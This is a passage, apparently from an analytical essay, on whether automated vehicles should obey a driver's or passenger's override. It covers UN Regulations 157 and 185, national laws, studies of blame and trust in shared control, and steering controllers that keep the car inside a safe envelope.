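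Another amendment, in force since July 2022, covers cars without a driver. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while the car is using an automated driving system, but only within a country whose technical rules and law on operating such vehicles the system complies with. The amendment doesn't mention override, so the panic-button question depends on technical regulations and national statutes.

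### What a driver can do under UN Regulation No. 157

The most detailed rules on override are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems do all the driving on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver stays belted in her seat, ready to respond to a transition demand, as at Level 3. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

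According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the clauses that follow are more restrictive. They define an override as an input to a control that takes priority over the system's steering or speed while the system is still active. Deactivation is a separate event, in which the system switches off and the driver has to do all the driving. A driver can therefore override part of the system's driving without taking over all of it.

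| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uses the off control while in control of the steering | The system switches off |
| Turns the wheel with enough force for long enough | Her steering takes priority, and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | Her braking takes priority, and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | Her braking takes priority, the car keeps steering, and it issues a transition demand |
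| Presses the accelerator without holding the wheel | The car may speed up, but only if it still meets the regulation's safety requirements. It also issues a transition demand |
| Switches on the indicator | The car issues a transition demand |

These are the normal effects. The regulation allows exceptions in an emergency or after a severe failure.

The regulation rules out the red button that Gerdes and Thornton described, at least as a way to take over driving. The off control must stay visible whenever the system is on, but an accidental touch must not be enough to trigger it. A manufacturer could require a long press, a double press or two presses at once. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when she turns the system off, for example by having the off control on the steering wheel or by checking that she is holding the wheel. If the woman with the book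 slapped a button on the dashboard with the book still in her other hand, the car could not lawfully switch off its steering.

She could still stamp on the brake. The car would brake as hard as she wanted while it kept steering, and she would have time to put the book down. This is much better for a frightened person than a button that gives her all the controls at once, because she can probably brake correctly within a second.

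The force and duration needed to override the steering must vary with how attentive the driver is. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking in the mirrors, or has her head turned mainly towards the driving task. The regulation doesn't give figures, so manufacturers choose the thresholds and justify them to the organisation that tests the car. Presumably a driver looking at a book will have to turn the wheel harder or for longer.

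A separate, looser test determines whether the driver is available to take over. The vehicle must have detected two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. A driver absorbed in a novel could easily pass this test but would fail the test for attention.

When the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to another function that keeps it moving or steering. This rule would prevent the problem that NHTSA found in Autopilot, whose cruise control stayed on after drivers accidentally cancelled the steering. Safety systems such as automatic emergency braking must stay on, so a driver who takes over still has some protection, unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, whose car had its factory-fitted emergency braking turned off.

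### When the car may refuse

Two clauses in Regulation No. 157 let the car put its own judgement above the driver's. Both depend on an "imminent collision risk", which the regulation defines as a situation that leads to a collision unless the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more. For a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent when the distance to it falls to:

d = v² / (2 × 5) = v² / 10

At 20 m/s, this distance is 40 m, or two seconds of driving. At 130 km/h (about 36 m/s), it is 130 m, or 3.6 seconds.

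The first clause, paragraph 6.2.5.3, applies when a car is already making an emergency manoeuvre, meaning it is braking hard or steering to avoid a collision. The system may then delay switching off until the risk of an imminent collision has gone. The clause appears in a list of ways to switch off the system with the driving controls, but its wording is general, so it probably covers the off control too.

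The second clause, paragraph 6.3.6, is for a danger that the driver is about to create. The car may reduce or suppress the effect of her steering, braking or accelerating if two conditions hold:

1. The system has detected an imminent collision risk.
2. That risk is "due to this driver input".

Together, these clauses are the closest thing in law to an answer to Gerdes and Thornton's question about an imminent collision. They allow the car to keep control but don't require it to. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s had an obstacle 35 m ahead and half a second to spare. It would need to brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop, so the risk is imminent. The car must begin an emergency manoeuvre, and if the woman then tries to switch the system off, the car is allowed to finish braking first.

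The second clause fits the crash in Mountain View, where a Waymo test driver moved into a lane that a motorcyclist had just entered. Regulation No. 157 doesn't apply on a city street in California. If it had applied, and the van's software had detected that the lane change would cause a collision that gentle braking could not prevent, the van could have resisted the driver's steering.

Because both clauses only give permission, two approved cars could respond in opposite ways to the same turn of the wheel. Another part of the regulation seems to favour refusing the override. While the system is active, it must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. An override, by definition, happens while the system is still active, so a regulator could argue that a car that lets its driver steer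 into a lorry it has detected has broken this duty. The manufacturer could reply that the driver caused the collision, and that the drafters would have written "shall" instead of "may" if they had wanted the car to stop her.

#### The seconds before the risk is imminent

The threshold depends only on how hard the car has to brake, so it doesn't account for how long a person needs to take over. Suppose the obstacle is 50 m away and the car is still travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, so the risk isn't imminent and the car isn't allowed to delay returning control. The woman takes hold of the wheel, switches the system off, and needs 2.7 seconds to begin braking, about the average takeover time in experiments. The car would cover 54 m in that time, so it hits the obstacle at full speed.

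With a takeover time of 2.7 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², she needs 79 m to stop. Between 79 m and 40 m, the regulation lets her take over a car that she can't stop in time. In practice, automatic emergency braking, which has to stay on, would probably intervene, and someone who has taken hold of the wheel may respond faster than average. But a threshold based on the machine's abilities can still come too late for a human.

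The regulation gives the driver more time when the car starts the handover. The car must allow enough time for a safe transition and keep driving throughout. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the transition demand. That is slightly longer than the average recommendation Liang and colleagues found across studies, so it is reasonable for most people. For someone as slow as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, the car would have to stop by itself.

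#### What the car has detected

The system is permitted to suppress a driver's input based on what it has detected, even if the detection is wrong. If the car mistakes a reflection for a solid object, for example, it may suppress the driver's attempt to accelerate through the empty space. The clause has no separate test for how reliable the detection must be, although the manufacturer must show elsewhere in the approval process that the system as a whole is acceptably safe.

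Read literally, the clause even permits the refusal described earlier, in which a person brakes hard for an obstacle the car hasn't detected and the car overrules them because it predicts that the van behind will hit it. The drafters probably had steering and acceleration in mind, but the clause applies to "any control".

Some newer driving software may make the condition harder to check. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes "end-to-end" systems in its summary of a Japanese paper for an October 2026 meeting of UN experts. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, and engineers have limited insight into how it reaches its decisions. The Japanese paper raises the difficulty of investigating accidents. If such a car resisted its driver, an investigator might struggle to establish that it had detected a collision risk.

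### The new global rules

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, not only those that keep to a lane on a motorway. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets out similar requirements for countries with other systems, such as the United States.

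Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments as a draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted and then enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

The global technical regulation has no direct effect on any car. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each party is expected to start the process of incorporating some or all of it into national law. A government that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on a draft of the global regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

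Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the cars are in use, and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits override, because no single test can reproduce everything a frightened driver might do. It also gives the manufacturer more room to decide how its car responds, and may make it harder for the public to learn what that response is.

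#### Looking in the right place

Before the car hands over to a person, it has to establish that she is "suitably engaged". One condition is that her gaze is directed to "the driving task relevant area". In May 2026, the drafters changed "a" to "the" in this phrase. An explanation proposed alongside the change divides the area into zones, including the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Depending on the situation, a person might need to have looked at one zone or several.

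A gaze condition would keep the car from handing control to a person who is still looking at her book. But looking at the road is weak evidence that she is ready to drive, because she can look without understanding what the car is about to do. Requiring her to check several zones would help, though it would take up more of the time she has.

#### Must the car do as the person asks?

Within months of the vote, governments were trying to change the rules on deactivation. By May 2026, the working group behind the regulations had already listed the subject as needing amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, submitted for the October meeting in Sydney.

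One of the sponsors' concerns is that readers could misinterpret the text as requiring the system to begin deactivating whenever a person asks. They would state that, for one of the two classes of automated driving feature, the system may begin deactivating only if it can assess that the person is available to become the driver. This class apparently consists of features that can operate without a human in reserve, like those at Level 4. If a passenger who had been asleep in the driver's seat pressed the button, the car might therefore not give her control.

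The sponsors also want it to be clear that the system must respond to a request to deactivate. These two aims are compatible, because a car can respond to a request without granting it. Their other proposals set out how it should do so:

- The car would keep safe control until the handover was complete, reducing its steering and braking gradually as the person took over. If this made the car's movement unsafe, the system could increase its control again.
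- If the person was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover. It would then bring itself to a safer condition or, if the person had started the handover, it could go back to driving as before.
- The car would have to tell the person promptly that the handover had ended, and why.
- If there was too little time for a handover, the car would go straight to the safer condition instead of starting one.

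The last proposal would answer Gerdes and Thornton's question more firmly than Regulation No. 157 does, because it would require a car that predicted a collision within a second or two to deal with it, while the regulation only permits the car to do so. But the proposal seems to be mainly about handovers that the car starts. How far it would apply when a driver grabs the wheel would depend on the final wording that governments agree on.

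The sponsors would also change the test for being suitably engaged. A person would no longer need to be touching the steering wheel, but she would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. This change is sensible because a hand on the wheel was a poor sign of readiness in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA investigated.

Other proposals address failures that passengers have already experienced. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for faults that affect a whole fleet, like the one that stranded Apollo Go's passengers in Wuhan. The United Kingdom has suggested considering what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive.

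Some of the draft guidance gives police officers and others who direct traffic more explicit authority over the car than it gives passengers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system must have a way to respond to their instructions, such as to pull over, move out of the way or stop after a collision. The manufacturer could meet this requirement by using a remote operator or by letting the officer drive the car.

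A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would also stop Regulation No. 157 from applying to a lane keeping system approved under the new regulation. The manufacturer could then no longer rely on Regulation No. 157's detailed permission to suppress a driver's input, and would have to justify the same behaviour under the new regulation's broader requirements.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

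National laws differ mainly over whether they require a person on board who can take control. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including ones with no driver's seat. As adopted in 2022, it requires that passengers be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. Passengers therefore get the safe stop that most robotaxi companies already offer, but no right to steer or choose where the car stops.

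Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required that drivers be able to manually override or switch off a highly or fully automated driving function at any time. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must resume control without delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. In 2021, Germany added rules for driverless vehicles in approved areas. These give a remote "technical supervisor", rather than a driver, the power to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

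Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, was more worried about sudden handovers than about vehicles refusing to return control. One of its 20 rules requires the technology to be designed so that a driver almost never has to take over abruptly in an emergency. The vehicle should instead reach a safe condition without human help. The commission also wanted it to be clear at every moment whether the human or the machine was responsible.

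These rules count strongly against Uber's design in the Tempe crash, but they give less guidance on a driver who takes control without being asked. The commission put the protection of human life above other interests while also valuing people's freedom to make their own decisions. These two principles conflict when a car ignores its driver to save her.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on handovers that the car starts. Some self-driving features need a person ready to take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". When the car issues a "transition demand", telling this person to take control, it must give them enough time to prepare and do so. It must keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. A car that issued a transition demand one second before a predicted crash would not meet these conditions.

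American states have taken almost opposite positions. California's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles requires a control for switching the automation off that the operator can reach easily. The operator must also be able to take over in several ways, including by using the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. Gerdes and Thornton, working in California, found a similar arrangement in every vehicle they knew of. The state has since allowed cars with no driver on board under additional rules. Texas has allowed automated vehicles to operate without a human on board since 2017, and requiring a manual override would make little sense in an empty car.

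An override requirement protects people only if someone is present and able to use it. For cars with a driver, Germany requires that the driver be able to override the system "at any time". This is sensible when the driver is awake and has several seconds to act, but it also applies at the moment when taking over is most likely to kill someone. Regulation No. 157 handles this better because it lets the driver take over in ordinary conditions but allows the car to block the override in an emergency.

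### When pressing a pedal is a mistake

A rule for ordinary cars already lets a machine disregard a driver's command. UN Regulation No. 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error", deals with drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. It applies when a car is standing still with an obstacle close in front of it. If the driver suddenly presses the accelerator hard, the car must limit its acceleration so that it either misses the obstacle or hits it more slowly.

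The movement of the pedal and the position of the wall are enough to show that the command is probably a mistake, without any evidence of what the driver was thinking, because hardly anyone wants to accelerate at full power into a wall a metre away. A wrong refusal also does little harm, because the car is stationary and the driver can try again. Both arguments for refusing the command are much weaker during a swerve at 45 mph, when the driver may have a good reason for what she does and can't try again.

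The rule wouldn't have applied to the crash in Katy, Texas, because the Tesla was already moving and the United States doesn't apply UN regulations of this kind. But the same reasoning would support limiting how fast a car can accelerate towards a house it has detected, however hard the driver presses the accelerator.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains the closest legal description of a panic button. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". For a car, the safe state matters more than the button, because stopping in the middle lane of an elevated ring road would not be safe.

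Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, so a passenger can't rely on it to demand a stop button. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. The Commission could therefore use Article 14's wording in future rules for automated vehicles. Those rules would have to specify what counts as a safe state on a motorway, in a tunnel or with someone trapped under the car.

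## Who is blamed, and does an override make people trust the vehicle?

Gerdes and Thornton thought the answer to the panic-button question would probably depend on whether society comes to see automated vehicles as more capable cars or as robots with responsibilities. People who use a tool normally decide what to do with it and are responsible for the result. If society holds the car responsible for its decisions, it seems unfair to let a passenger overrule it and then blame the car for the crash.

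*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar contrast. Kuipers, a computer scientist, says we can view AI as a technology like nuclear power or genetic engineering, whose costs and benefits people must weigh before they deploy it. He says we can also view it as a way to create agents that perceive the world and make their own ethical decisions. Before anyone deployed such an agent, he would want to know how it represents and uses ethical knowledge.

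However, people can decide who should answer for a crash without first deciding what an automated car is. When brakes fail because of a manufacturing fault, people can hold the manufacturer responsible without believing that the brakes made a decision, and they can treat driving software the same way. It is harder to decide whether a person who can press a panic button should share the responsibility.

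### Should responsibility and final authority go together?

It is unfair to hold a person responsible for something she could not have prevented. It is also unwise to give final authority to someone who won't have to answer for the result, because she has less reason to be careful. Both points suggest that the same party should have both final authority and responsibility. A company that answers for every crash its cars cause should then be able to refuse a command it expects to cause one, and a passenger who can overrule the car at any moment should answer for what it does.

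Suppose the woman never looks up from her book. Her car has a button that would stop it immediately, but she doesn't press it, and the car hits and kills a pedestrian its sensors missed. She had final authority throughout, so on this argument she is responsible for the death. That seems wrong if the company told her she could read. Any train passenger can pull the alarm handle, but nobody holds the passengers responsible for a collision when none of them pulls it.

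The argument fails here because having a button that stops the car doesn't oblige her to watch the road. She would deserve blame if she had agreed to watch, or if she had seen the pedestrian in time and chosen to do nothing. If a robotaxi passenger knows that somebody is trapped under the car and can keep it still by pressing a button, she ought to press it, even though supervising the car isn't her job.

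A passenger who presses the button at the wrong moment bears some responsibility for that choice. The company also bears some, even though the passenger had the final say, because it designed the button to give the steering to someone who might be reading.

Accepting legal responsibility gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not by itself entitle the company to final authority. If the car wrongly refuses when a passenger presses the panic button, she may die, while the company may have to pay damages.

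### Who people blame after a crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a back-up driver, whose job was to monitor the main driver and correct any mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine, so some cars let the machine override the human and others let the human override the machine.

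The stories described two kinds of mistake. In a missed intervention, the main driver stays in a lane where a pedestrian is walking, and the back-up driver fails to swerve, although swerving would have killed nobody. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a safe course, but the back-up driver swerves into another lane and kills a pedestrian there.

The first study had 786 participants and the second had 779. They rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them. The second study also included cars with only one driver, and produced these average scores:

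| Main driver | Back-up driver | Car stays in its lane and kills a pedestrian | Car swerves and kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | Human 76, machine 36 | Human 85, machine 18 |
| Human | Machine | Human 73, machine 49 | Human 24, machine 78 |
| Machine | Human | Human 70, machine 60 | Human 83, machine 22 |
| Machine | None | Human 33, machine 76 | Human 30, machine 81 |

The machine's score is for either the car or its manufacturer, depending on which version a participant read.

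After a bad intervention, participants mostly blamed whoever had swerved, whether human or machine. They would presumably have put most of the blame on Waymo's test driver in Mountain View. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine in both kinds of shared car.

The first study provides the clearest evidence that a human's presence reduces the machine's share of blame. When the machine was the main driver and missed the pedestrian, its blame score was 57 with a human back-up and 68 with another machine as back-up, even though it made the same mistake both times. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are worse drivers does not explain the difference.

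In a third study, 973 participants judged crashes in which the choice was between killing one pedestrian and killing five. They did not blame humans significantly more than machines. The pattern may therefore not apply when the right action is unclear, as it often would be to someone pressing a panic button.

The most relevant scores for a passenger who had a button and didn't press it are 70, for a human who could have overridden the machine, and 33, for a human with no control. But the human who scored 70 also had the job of monitoring the machine, so the experiments can't separate the effect of being able to override it from the effect of having to monitor it. The woman with the book can override the machine but doesn't have to monitor it. Her score might fall between the two, but no participant judged a case like hers.

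A passenger with no control scored 33, which is surprisingly high. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think passengers accept some responsibility by getting into the car. But participants also gave 36 to an ordinary car or its manufacturer when a human driver hit the pedestrian, so some may have been reluctant to choose a score near zero.

The research later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, it drew on almost 5,000 people, who again blamed the human more when both drivers had made mistakes. The institute suggests that the public does not yet see an AI-controlled car as an independent agent that can decide freely.

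If so, society still sees the vehicles as "more capable cars" in Gerdes and Thornton's contrast. But participants blamed a machine driving alone as much as a human driving alone, with a score of 76 for each. They may have been blaming the company, since they gave similar scores to the car and its manufacturer. Awad and colleagues also suggest that people may blame a car only in the way they blame a forest fire for forcing residents from their homes. In either case, people could blame the machine heavily without thinking of it as an agent.

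These scores measure attitudes, not behaviour. Participants in the first two studies answered in 2017, when few people had ridden in an automated car, and they read short stories in which the mistakes were obvious. Jurors, by contrast, hear evidence from both sides and have to agree on a verdict. Awad and colleagues do cite a real example, the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry, but the press focused on the driver and on an unfounded rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film.

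### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and the company that made it.

A panic button that returns control could easily put the woman with the book in this position. If the car returns steering to her half a second before it hits the van, the crash report will name her as the driver. The company can say that she chose to take over, although no one could have avoided the van in the time she had.

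The term fits Uber's operator in Tempe less well, because she had working controls and a duty to watch the road. Even so, a person who is partly at fault can also be blamed for a company's failures.

The results from Awad and colleagues support part of Elish's idea. People blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human, but they did not blame that human much more than a human in the same role with a human partner. In the first study, a human back-up driver who missed the pedestrian received a blame score of 73 when the main driver was a machine and 74 when it was another human. However, people blamed a human back-up driver much more than a passenger who had no control.

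This gives companies a reason to include an override even when hardly anyone could use it. In the second study, adding a human back-up to a machine that failed to detect a pedestrian lowered the machine's score from 76 to 60. A company that offers a panic button, and whose terms of service require users to supervise the car, might hope for the same effect. The override would make the car look safer and the company less guilty, but it might not protect pedestrians at all.

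Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, calls a vehicle autonomous only if nobody has real-time responsibility for operating it. In his view, a vehicle isn't autonomous if a person on board or a remote monitor can be blamed for a mistake that leads to a crash (Koopman and colleagues). This definition would make it harder for a company that advertised a car as autonomous to blame a passenger for failing to press the button.

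Koopman presumably uses "can be blamed" to mean that someone could fairly be blamed. If it meant only that somebody might blame her, no car with a passenger would be autonomous, because participants in the surveys gave even a powerless passenger a blame score of 33. The definition also has to allow for a passenger who grabs the wheel of a car that was driving itself safely. She may well be to blame for the resulting crash, but this doesn't show that she was responsible for the driving before she intervened. With those qualifications, the definition is a useful test of whether a company is taking responsibility for what it sells.

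Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers after crashes in which both the human and the machine made mistakes. Before the 1960s, they explain, carmakers largely escaped liability for crash injuries because the blame went to drivers. Regulation then introduced the idea that a car should protect its occupants in a crash, and manufacturers had to improve their designs. Awad and colleagues think cars with shared control may need national safety rules for the same reason.

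Koopman expects the public to be much harsher. He argues that whenever an automated vehicle kills someone, people will see the victim but not the people the technology has saved. This was one reason he once said that such vehicles should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. The two predictions are compatible, because Koopman is describing crashes caused by the vehicle rather than by a driver's error. The public may react least to crashes of cars with a human back-up, where that person is most likely to be unprepared.

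Blame could also affect how people behave in an emergency. Participants rated a human back-up driver's blame at 70 for failing to swerve and 83 for swerving wrongly, so an unsure driver who wants to avoid blame has a slight reason to do nothing. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers might even learn not to correct a machine that has overridden them, so that the machine takes the blame. This is speculation, since the studies did not observe anyone driving, and a frightened person probably isn't thinking about blame.

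### Trust that matches what the car can do

Whether a passenger presses the button depends partly on how much she trusts the car. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes trust as calibrated when a person's expectations match what the system can do.

A person who trusts a car too much may stop watching when she still needs to, while one who trusts it too little may take over when it is driving well. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what the car can do, rather than as much trust as possible. If a panic button makes passengers feel safe in a car that often fails to detect pedestrians, it has made their trust less accurate.

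Passengers also need to know how far they can trust the button. The button marked "Stop" in Tesla's Cybercab signals the car to pull over, so a passenger who expects it to stop the car on the spot trusts it too much.

### Does a stop button make people trust the car?

Avgousti tested 36 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car travelling through a city and along a motorway. Participants had two buttons. "Inform" made the car more cautious for seven seconds, usually by slowing it down. "Intervene" made the car stop if it had been driving on, or drive on if it had been stopping. Neither button let participants steer, so the buttons were closer to the controls in a robotaxi than to the red button that Gerdes and Thornton described.

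Everyone took three rides in the same order:

1. A five-minute ride with no buttons and no explanations of what the car was doing.
2. A five-minute ride with the buttons. Avgousti told participants to press them as much as they could, to learn how they worked.
3. A ten-minute ride with the buttons, in which the car also explained its actions by voice or text. Participants were to press only when they felt it was necessary.

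Avgousti concludes that the buttons increased trust among people who viewed them positively. The 17 participants who did so gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.35 from the other 19. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Avgousti measured trust in the car only after the third ride, when everybody had the buttons, so there is no trust score without the buttons for comparison. People who liked the buttons also tended to trust the car, but some of them may simply have liked automation, since participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with it also trusted the car more (a correlation of 0.48).

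The result could also be due to chance. It was the only significant one among six main comparisons. If none of the six effects were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 would be:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The participants' preferences are more informative. When asked which ride caused the least discomfort, 32 of the 36 chose the one with both buttons and explanations. The order of the rides may partly explain this, because that ride always came last, when people were used to the simulator. One participant wrote that having the option to intervene "gave me peace of mind, even though I hardly used it".

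Twelve people, however, preferred having neither buttons nor explanations to having buttons alone. One of them found control without explanations more stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". That person felt a duty to intervene because they could, which is similar to the reasoning in the argument about final authority. Even if a company tells passengers that they don't need to supervise the car, a large red button may make them feel that they do.

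Preferences and trust scores measure attitudes. The behavioural evidence is that people pressed the buttons about seven times each during the ten-minute ride. The ride included only five events, such as a van blocking the lane, and the car was programmed to handle them all itself. If passengers in real cars behaved like this, most presses would be false alarms, and a car that stopped for each one would be almost unusable.

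Real passengers would probably press less often. Avgousti had just encouraged the participants to use the buttons freely, and pressing them in a simulator had no serious consequences. The simulated car also ignored traffic lights and speed limits and didn't signal, which may have made it look faulty. And the total includes presses of "Inform", which were usually only requests for more caution.

People who trusted the car more pressed the panic button slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (about −0.28 in both the voice and text groups) and not significant in either group. With 18 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a stronger relationship. Still, the result suggests that a company shouldn't use a satisfaction survey to predict how its passengers will use a panic button.

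Participants also disagreed about when a press was necessary. Avgousti counted an intervention as unnecessary if it changed the car's plan without preventing a collision, but some participants thought it was reasonable to press a button to avoid hard last-second braking. Avgousti suggests letting passengers adjust the car's driving style, for example by choosing a larger safety margin. This could prevent many presses that have nothing to do with danger, making the remaining ones better evidence that something is wrong.

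### Would drivers accept a car that overrides them?

In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues studied a car that takes control from its driver, the opposite of a panic button. They argue that a car is ethically obliged to intervene if it detects a threat and can work out how to avoid it, a strong form of the life rule. They asked 24 people, recruited from the engineering company Bosch and a German university, to drive in a simulator built around a BMW cockpit.

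On one route, a police car crossed at high speed just as the participant pulled away from a junction, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other route, the participant missed a turning while using a phone, and the car braked hard and made the turn, although nobody was in danger until it intervened. Half of the participants on each route heard only beeps, while the others heard a spoken explanation.

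After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 participants said they would like such a system in their own car. The other thought he had the situation under control, and the beeping made him feel accused of a mistake. Opinions about the missed turning were mixed. One person liked the idea because he often got lost, and another was afraid of losing his driving skills.

The same people were much less enthusiastic when they answered general questions about trust and responsibility in a later questionnaire. Only eight preferred to hand control to the car in critical situations, ten said it would depend or were undecided, and six wanted to drive without automation. One wrote that the car should "stand above my orders", as long as its decisions were correct.

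Both sets of answers are attitudes, and it isn't obvious that either is more accurate than the other. People gave the first set just after the car had saved them from a simulated crash, when its advantages were easy to see. For the second, they were asked to accept a general principle without knowing how often the car would be wrong. The car in the simulator was always right about the danger, so the study can't show how drivers would feel about one that braked for false alarms, such as reflections. Fourteen of the 24 said they would stop using the technology if it behaved erratically and lost their trust, and only two said they would use it again.

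Maurer and colleagues also filmed the participants' hands and feet. Most people kept pressing the accelerator during the emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision. If the accelerator had taken priority over the automatic braking, most of them would have cancelled the help that nearly all of them later said they wanted. Pressing the pedal was probably not a deliberate command, since they had only just pulled away and had little time to react.

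On the route with the missed turning, people fought the system by steering against it, braking or accelerating. They could see no danger that would justify a sudden manoeuvre, so they had less reason to accept one. A driver who resists may be objecting to the purpose of the manoeuvre, while one who keeps a foot on the accelerator may not have noticed that the car has taken over. If the car treats both as the same command, it will misclassify one of them.

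In the near-collision, some participants responded to the start of the spoken explanation by lifting their foot from the accelerator. They then waited longer than the others before driving on, and one asked whether it was all right to drive again. An explanation can stop a driver from working against the car, but it also has to make clear when she is in control again. Another participant accused the car of lying when it said it had prevented an accident. Everyone who heard that message later said they wanted the system, so an angry reaction during an override doesn't necessarily mean that a driver rejects it.

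All but one of the participants wanted a warning before the car took control, but there may be no time for one in the emergencies the system is meant for. Drivers could instead learn beforehand what the car will do, just as a passenger could learn what a panic button does before the journey starts.

### An off switch at 70 mph

People can want an override without wanting it to work at every moment. For *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) held focus groups with 32 people about automated systems in the home, and one discussion turned to cars. A participant called Paul said the off button was the most important thing on a machine. He imagined a car that refused to start because its owner had drunk a couple of beers, even though somebody was bleeding to death and needed to get to hospital.

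John, another participant, agreed that technology should have an off switch but would not want a car to switch off while he was "driving 70 miles an hour down the highway". Claire pointed out that switching off every smart feature would also remove useful ones such as cruise control. She preferred a "sliding scale" of how smart the car should be.

These remarks come from three people in a study mainly about thermostats, shopping and household energy, so they don't show how common such views are. But they show why a survey that asks only whether people want an off switch could mislead a car designer. Paul and John would both answer yes, but Paul is thinking of a parked car that won't start, and John of a moving car that still needs someone or something to drive it.

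## Can control be divided instead of handed over whole?

Envelope protection divides control by letting the driver choose among safe paths while the computer rules out the others. Designers can also give the person and the car control at different times, or let the person order a stop while the car selects the place. Gerdes and Thornton, however, wrote that ultimate authority must lie with either the machine or the human.

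### Following the driver inside a safe region

The controller that Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes designed in 2013 is for a steer-by-wire car, in which a computer sits between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control*, set out its equations. The controller converts the position of the steering wheel into the sideways force that the front tyres would produce, F_driver. It then plans its own forces, F(0), F(1) and so on, over 30 short time steps, and chooses the plan with the lowest value of:

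Σ |F_driver − F(k)| + Σ γ(k) (F(k) − F(k−1))²

The first sum measures how far the car departs from the driver's steering over the first 11 steps. The second sum penalizes jerky steering, and γ sets the weight of that penalty. In effect, the driver's command replaces the desired path in Gerdes and Thornton's lane-following equation.

Every plan also has to stay within two envelopes. The stable handling envelope limits how fast the car rotates and how far it slides sideways, so that it doesn't spin. The environmental envelope is the strip of road that is clear of obstacles. If e is the sideways position of the car's centre, d is its width and b is a buffer, then:

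e_min + d/2 + b ≤ e ≤ e_max − d/2 − b

On a road 7 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide with a 0.3 m buffer on each side can put its centre anywhere in a band 4.6 m wide. If a van blocks half the road, the band narrows to 1.1 m beside it. The driver steers freely within the band, and the controller intervenes only when her steering would take the car out of it.

The controller recalculates its plan 100 times a second and applies only the first force each time. Balachandran and colleagues simulated a driver who held the wheel straight while heading for an obstacle. At first the controller's plan differed from the driver's steering only in the later steps. About half a second later the first step differed too, and the car steered round the obstacle by itself.

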